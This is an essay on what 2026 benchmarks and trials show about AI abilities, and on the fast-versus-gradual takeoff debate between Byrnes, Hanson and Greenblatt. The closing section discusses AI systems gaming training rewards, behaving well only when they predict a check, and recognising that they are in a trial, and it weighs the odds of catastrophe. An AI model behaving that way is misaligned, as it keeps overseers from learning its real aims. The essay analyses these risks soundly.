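Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks that take 70 minutes, a difference in length of about ten times. If Astra made mistakes at a constant rate, the difference would be only about three times, so task length alone doesn't explain its failures. It must fail a fair number of tasks that take a person an hour or two, while completing others that take a long working day. A manager would find it harder to plan around unpredictable failures on one-hour jobs than around a worker who tires after three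 hours.

The people in the data that Mineault and colleagues used finished only half of the 90-minute tasks. They are a weak baseline because many of them were working outside their own speciality, and an expert who had spent years on the same program would probably have done better.

### Judging which research to do

Someone who runs a laboratory spends far more time deciding what to work on than proving theorems. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE* (2026) by asking models which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that people would agree with those verdicts 77% of the time.

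With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. The best model's score was therefore barely distinguishable from chance, but it was too far from the human estimate for chance to explain the difference.

Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored close to 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is small, so these results are better evidence of no progress than of decline. In mathematics, by contrast, the same few months brought more progress than the previous three decades.

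The test is also limited because experts agree on only 77% of the pairs, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to better research. A model that judged research perfectly might often disagree with the experts and get a mediocre score, though it would be surprising if that score were so close to chance.

### Running a shop

Running a business requires many small decisions over weeks or months, and a bad one may not show up in the accounts until much later. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, simulates this with a vending machine. A model starts with $500 and has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the simulation. But in some runs it sold almost nothing, typically after it misread a delivery date and never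 recovered.

Around the same time, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a newer Claude model in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's office, in a trial called Project Vend. This shop lost money. Customers talked the model into discounts, and it bought metal cubes at their request and sold them at a loss. It also turned down $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. In a second phase, in late 2025, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, but staff could still talk them into bad deals.

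One person's single attempt is a very weak human baseline, and both trials are old. Still, a weaker model made money in the simulation while a stronger one lost money in the office. The arithmetic of buying and selling was similar in both, but the office also had customers who enjoyed testing what the shopkeeper would agree to, and a model trained to be helpful is an easy target. Many jobs with lasting responsibility, such as purchasing or negotiation, involve people who gain from the other side's mistakes.

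### Physical skill

Nurses, plumbers and cooks use skills that have been harder to automate than chess. Games again provide the clearest comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a table tennis robot against 29 people it had never played. It won every match against beginners, 55% of those against intermediate players and none against advanced ones. Robots have improved since then, but table tennis has one kind of ball, a fixed table and a point every few seconds, so even a champion robot would not show that robots can do the more varied work of a nurse or plumber.

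Plumbing is hard for robots to learn because every kitchen is different and little of the work has been recorded. Language models could learn from the internet, but no comparable record exists of what hands feel when a rusted nut begins to turn. Robots can gather this data themselves, but much more slowly than a computer can play chess against itself, and they break things while they learn. Replacing human workers requires this kind of manual skill, although superintelligence in Good's or Bostrom's sense does not.

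### Learning on the job

A language model loses what it learned in a conversation unless it is saved, whereas a new employee who is told on Monday where the files are will still know on Tuesday. Developers get around this by letting models write notes to themselves, search past conversations or add to shared files. In the Fermat project, the growing collection of finished Lean proofs served as a shared memory, because any agent could build on a lemma another had proved.

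Such aids matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Much of its apparent inability to learn a game came from forgetting what it had learned.

Notes work less well for knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as which client exaggerates, or how finished a draft should be before a particular editor sees it. They also don't improve the model itself. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November Anthropic could repeat the 11-day Fermat project in 30 hours. That improvement came with a new model, Fable 5.2, whereas a person would have been faster the second time just from having done the job once.

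### What the strong fields have in common

AI does best where answers are easy to check, where a model has many examples to learn from, and where feedback comes soon enough for it to try again. The clearest difference between the fields is how success is checked.

| Work | What decides whether it succeeded | Time to a verdict | AI against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematical problems | a program that checks every step, or expert readers | hours to weeks | above the best specialists |
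| Unfamiliar puzzle games | the game itself | seconds | above the median player in number of actions |
| A research group's own tasks | colleagues, by hand | hours | below the staff |
| Running a real shop | profit | weeks or months | prone to costly mistakes in 2025 |
| Choosing research proposals | expert opinion, or the results of the research | months or years | close to chance |

Mathematics moved into the top row only recently. As Quanta Magazine explains, models that translate ordinary arguments into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, can check their own work, but as late as May a large attempt to translate 26 textbooks was full of errors. By September the translation was good enough to handle the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. By November the company Axiom Math had also produced a computer-checkable version of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast existing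 proof that no single person had fully understood. In the process it found 96 minor errors in the published papers. In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt still treated a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as a good guide to what models could do.

Plentiful examples aren't enough by themselves for AI to exceed people. The internet holds many well-designed pages and research reports, yet models still fell short of Epoch AI's staff at making them. A clear score isn't enough either if it arrives slowly and other people are trying to lower it, as happened with the shop.

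It's tempting to conclude that human ability is simple wherever a machine has matched it. The theory of description length gives a reason for caution. A short program could list every possible text in order of length, run Lean's checker on each one, and print the first that proves the Riemann hypothesis. The length of that program sets a limit:

K(first proof) ≤ K(checker) + K(statement) + a small constant

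Some proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a description of at most a few million bits, even if it fills thousands of pages. The same is true of every provable theorem. But the program that searches for the proof would run for far longer than the age of the universe, and a mathematician's skill lies in avoiding almost all of that search. When Claude finds a proof in weeks, it uses a huge set of learned weights, and nobody has shown that those weights contain anything simple. The results of 2026 are strong evidence that engineers can produce mathematical ability without a theory of it, but weak evidence that the ability has a short description.

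The formula does suggest why scoring matters so much. Where a checker exists, a few pages of code define success completely, and developers can train a system to meet that definition. Nobody has written such a definition of a good research proposal or a well-run shop. The only definition available may be the opinions of experienced people, which take far more bits to describe and differ from person to person. Success in these fields may therefore be complicated to specify even if the thinking it requires is no more complicated than a mathematician's.

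ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that AI progress on an ability is often held up by the lack of a good score to train against. Working out an unfamiliar game looked like a distinctly human ability in March, but once there was a test to aim at, developers went from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Newer models did no better on *TASTE* three months later, but it isn't a fair test of this idea, because its 92 pairs are far too few to train on and its labels record what experts expect rather than what happened. A fair test would need thousands of proposals whose results are already known, and the value of good research often takes years to become clear.

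## What the complexity of intelligence implies for speed and danger

AI systems still do worse than people at choosing research projects, running a shop and learning on the job. If each weakness has its own cause, developers will have to fix them one at a time, but if they all come from one missing idea, whoever finds it could fix them all at once.

People who study catastrophic risk care about how complex intelligence is because it affects how much warning the world would get. If one simple method underlies general ability, a small group might find it and build a system that passes human level within weeks, before anyone had tested it properly or built another strong enough to restrain it. If ability consists of many separate skills, many companies should advance at a similar pace, and faults should show up in systems that are still too weak to do great harm.

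### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, who thinks most of the human brain learns from scratch, argues for the first possibility. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that someone will discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He thinks developers are making up for its absence with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

His evidence is the human brain. Its design has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people have invented farming, science and rockets, which natural selection could not have prepared them for. People also don't need a new kind of brain for each new job. For example, someone who sits down at an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at using it within a few hours.

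Byrnes gives rough guesses for how the discovery would play out:

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess in 2025 |
|---|---|
| When the new method arrives | "probably 5 to 25 years" |
| Research needed to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |
| Computation to train one human-level system | under a thousandth of what GPT-4 took |
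| Time to train it from scratch to adult level | a couple of weeks |

The two years start only when the new method does something impressive that language models can't do. Most of the work would come before that, in obscure research with toy programs. Byrnes says nobody knows when it will happen, but he gives a range of about 2030 to 2050. He therefore expects a sudden transition, but not necessarily an early one.

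Most forecasts of a fast transition assume that AI systems will speed up AI research. Byrnes's doesn't, and he explains the difference with a rough formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows tenfold while the difficulty grows fourfold, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress that forecasters published in 2025, relies on effort growing in this way. By Byrnes's account, it allows millions of person-years for a step that he thinks would take 30 at most. He thinks the right method would make improvement so easy that ordinary effort would be enough.

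Byrnes answers the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful method by pointing out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis had resisted everyone even though its proof might turn out to be elegant. Alpöge and Claude's proof is enormous, so the Riemann hypothesis is a poor example for now. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a better one, because it had escaped researchers for decades, yet they found simpler proofs within days of the first.

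### Hanson's case for gradual progress

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects the exchanges between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who debated on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thought a small project might build an AI that improved itself until it overtook everyone else. Hanson answered that a capable mind needs a lot of detailed knowledge and many separate improvements, and that projects would copy or buy these from one another, so no single project would get far ahead.

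In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he expects this pattern because studies find that innovation consists mostly of small advances, with a few larger ones, and because citation counts suggest that academic fields don't advance in big lumps either. He told the podcast Manifold that all innovation is "a few elegant ideas and lots of messy details", and that it doesn't work until somebody sorts out the details.

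This is good evidence about the usual case, but weaker evidence against Byrnes, who accepts that such sudden breakthroughs are rare and whose argument requires only one. Citations also measure the attention a paper gets, which may differ from how much it makes possible.

Hanson's timeline has held up less well than his view of how AI would develop. In the same conversation, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and he saw nothing special about the current boom.

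### The record of language models

Language models don't fully support either side. One training method produced models that can translate, program and do mathematical research, which is hard to explain if each skill needs its own mechanism. But the progress took years, cost billions of dollars and left several companies with models of similar strength. Paul Christiano has criticised Yudkowsky's judgement partly because Yudkowsky once expected a small group, not a large industry, to develop powerful AI.

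In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to current systems took many years of research. He concludes that a short description doesn't guarantee a sudden jump in capability.

Byrnes thinks the record is misleading because language models get most of their power from imitating people. Human text makes a model useful long before it could have worked anything out for itself, but he expects imitation to stop helping much beyond what people already know. A system that learned without imitation would be more like AlphaZero, which began with random moves. It would look unimpressive for most of its development, and by the time it could do intellectual work that language models couldn't, it would already have nearly everything it needed to go further. He points to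 deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical language without having one around them, which a language model trained on text without grammar would not do.

Greenblatt replies that developers would combine an early, inefficient version of the method with human text or existing models and run it on a large cluster of computers, rather than wait for the finished method. He expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming processor. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help, because a person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat it would get in the way of learning.

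Another commenter on the essay argues that evolution can keep a change only if it is useful at the time, so the brain must contain many innovations that each helped on their own. Engineers who copied a few of them should therefore get a partly capable machine. But the engineers' progress could be sudden even if evolution's was gradual. Inventors developed the steam engine through cruder engines that all worked, yet someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may get nothing to move until the last piece is in place.

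Byrnes has changed his view a little in response to events since the essay. In February 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he should never have said language models would "plateau", since chess engines haven't plateaued either. He conceded that the models' abilities would probably have surprised him if he had made a firm guess. He still expected them to struggle more the further a task was from anything people had done.

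The mathematical results of that autumn count against this expectation, at least where a computer can check the answer. Byrnes's test of general ability is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. AI's weak results on ordinary office work suggest it is still some way from passing that test.

### Whether anything holds machines near human level

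A system that only imitated people might stay near their level. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* argues that a bigger language model can become superhuman at portraying an average person, but that person is still average. This limit applies to training on text alone. Reinforcement learning has already taken models past human mathematicians, so the limit matters mainly for work whose results are hard to check.

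Machines also have advantages that don't depend on better ideas. Byrnes lists larger networks, higher speed, stronger curiosity, copying and the chance to merge what separate copies have learned. The language model inside Centaur takes up 280 billion bits, so a fast network connection of 10 billion bits per second can copy it in 28 seconds. A company that wants another good human engineer has to find someone who took over twenty years to grow up and train. Copies can also use any notes that one of them saves, as with the shared proofs in the Fermat project.

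But copies also share the same faults. The amateur who beat a top Go program could have used the same trick against every copy of it. A thousand copies of one AI researcher might all miss the same idea, so they would be worth less than a thousand different researchers.

### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky's argument that all people share nearly the same brain design suggests that the gap between an average person and a genius is small, and that machines will cross it quickly. Measured times vary enormously:

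| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | first tournament win against a person (1967) | victory over the world champion (1997) | 30 years |
| Mathematics | gold-medal standard at the school Olympiad (July 2025) | hundreds of open research problems solved (October 2026) | 15 months |
| Go, in one training run of AlphaGo Zero | level of about the 1,000th-best player | somewhat better than the best player | 25 hours |

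The last row comes from Greenblatt's reading of a published training curve for AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. It covers a single training run of a program people already knew how to build. The chess row includes three decades in which people were still improving both programs and computers. People who disagree about whether the human range is narrow are often comparing a training run with the history of a field.

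Greenblatt also estimates how much more computation it takes to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play in Go. He puts a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. AlphaZero gained roughly 2 to 4 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in computation, so he estimates that crossing the gap would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. If a developer's computation grew fourfold a year, reaching that increase would take between two and a half and just over four years.

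He expects slower gains, of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, once general AI systems match the best people. If that rate held for the whole gap, the calculation would be:

(7.5 − 2) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 4.6 tenfold increases

10^4.6 ≈ 40,000 times as much computation

At fourfold growth a year, this would take more than seven years. Better methods would shorten all these times, and Byrnes expects a much better method. Whether the human range is wide or narrow therefore depends on how fast computation and methods improve, since these determine how long it takes to cross.

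### Experiments, data and physical limits

Even a machine far above human level might have to wait for the rest of the world. Suppose AI makes a share p of a project's working time s times faster and leaves the remainder as it was. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a drug needs two years of design and eight years of trials, then p, the share of the time that AI speeds up by doing the design work, is 0.2. Even if AI does that work 100 times faster, the project still takes about eight years instead of ten, which is only 1.25 times as fast. The same AI would make a software project about nine times as fast if 90% of the time was spent thinking and typing. But p isn't fixed, because a better designer might also need fewer trials if more of its drugs worked.

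Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they defend their view that AI will change society at the pace people and organisations can adapt to it. They do not use "normal" to mean mundane or predictable.

AI research is less exposed to these delays than medicine because its experiments run on computers, but it still needs those computers. Greenblatt thinks early versions of a new method would be so inefficient that the supply of chips would slow them down. Byrnes challenges anyone who expects slow progress to name a bottleneck that would let a new method do impressive work but hold it below superintelligence for years. Chips could be that bottleneck if Greenblatt is right about the inefficiency, but not if a single gaming processor is enough.

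### Evidence on "soon"

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI most, together with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18.

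Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward). OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came 28 years earlier. Overall, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme.

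These errors don't show that forecasters underestimated the pace of change in every area. Most of the forecasts concerned test scores and revenue. Todd and most others also correctly predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd may have overestimated the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

A second kind of evidence is about whether AI is already speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually deep access to a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

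METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index that combines many benchmark scores, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research.

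The estimate has serious limits. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI was already strongest. METR also reports that much of the evidence it found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of this evidence, so outsiders can't check it.

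Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that analysis too. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

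That extrapolation assumes that progress on the automated parts of research will carry over to the rest. In November, models were still close to chance at judging which research proposals experts would prefer. If choosing what to try takes up even a third of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, the formula for the drug project limits the overall speed-up to a factor of three. The doubling so far could have happened with or without such a limit.

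### Ability without a theory of aims

Speed matters more because the builders of these systems don't know in advance what they will be like. In a lecture that Fortune (2026) quotes, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that a language system could have a great deal of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people". Developers don't put in a system's aims (whatever results it tends to bring about) either, since they choose only the training score.

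Systems with very different aims can get the same score. The simulated cheetah that slid along on its back got as much reward as one that ran. That fault was easy to see, but a system that behaves well because it aims for the intended result could look identical in training to one that behaves well only when it predicts a check. If testers cover everything except 20 situations, and the system can behave well or badly in each, then 2^20 patterns of behaviour, over a million, fit the test results. Training makes some of these far more likely than others, but no existing theory lets builders work out which one they have produced. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider it unsafe to build such systems without understanding them.

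The usual reply is that engineers often manage without a theory. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, because experience showed what it did. AI developers can likewise test a system, look inside it for signs of what it is computing, and release it gradually. Hanson (2022) supports this approach in *Foom update*, observing that people have usually worked out how to control powerful things only once they had concrete examples, and that nobody in the year 1000 could usefully have planned for cars. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his view that a transition of about a decade would give ordinary software testing "plenty of time" to reveal problems, but asks why patterns in past economic growth should predict how long this transition will take.

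An AI system, unlike aspirin, can recognise that it is in a trial. Byrnes adds that a system that keeps learning may pass a test on something it doesn't yet understand and work it out later. He also expects that by the time systems of the new kind could help with safety research, inventing a superintelligence would be much easier for them. When Shapira asked him for the probability of a catastrophe, he chose 90%, with many caveats. That number depends heavily on his expectation of a sudden jump. Gradual progress would leave time to learn from failures, although it wouldn't guarantee that people stay in charge. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson himself predicts that artificial successors unlike us will eventually rule the planet.

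Two findings from November 2026 show that testing can currently replace theory, but only in part. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside evaluators who had seen private data agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, and they did so without a theory of what the models aim at. But they also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which suggests that a warning can come late even when people are looking for it.

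Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When a model completes even the hardest tasks in a test, evaluators learn only a lower bound on its ability.
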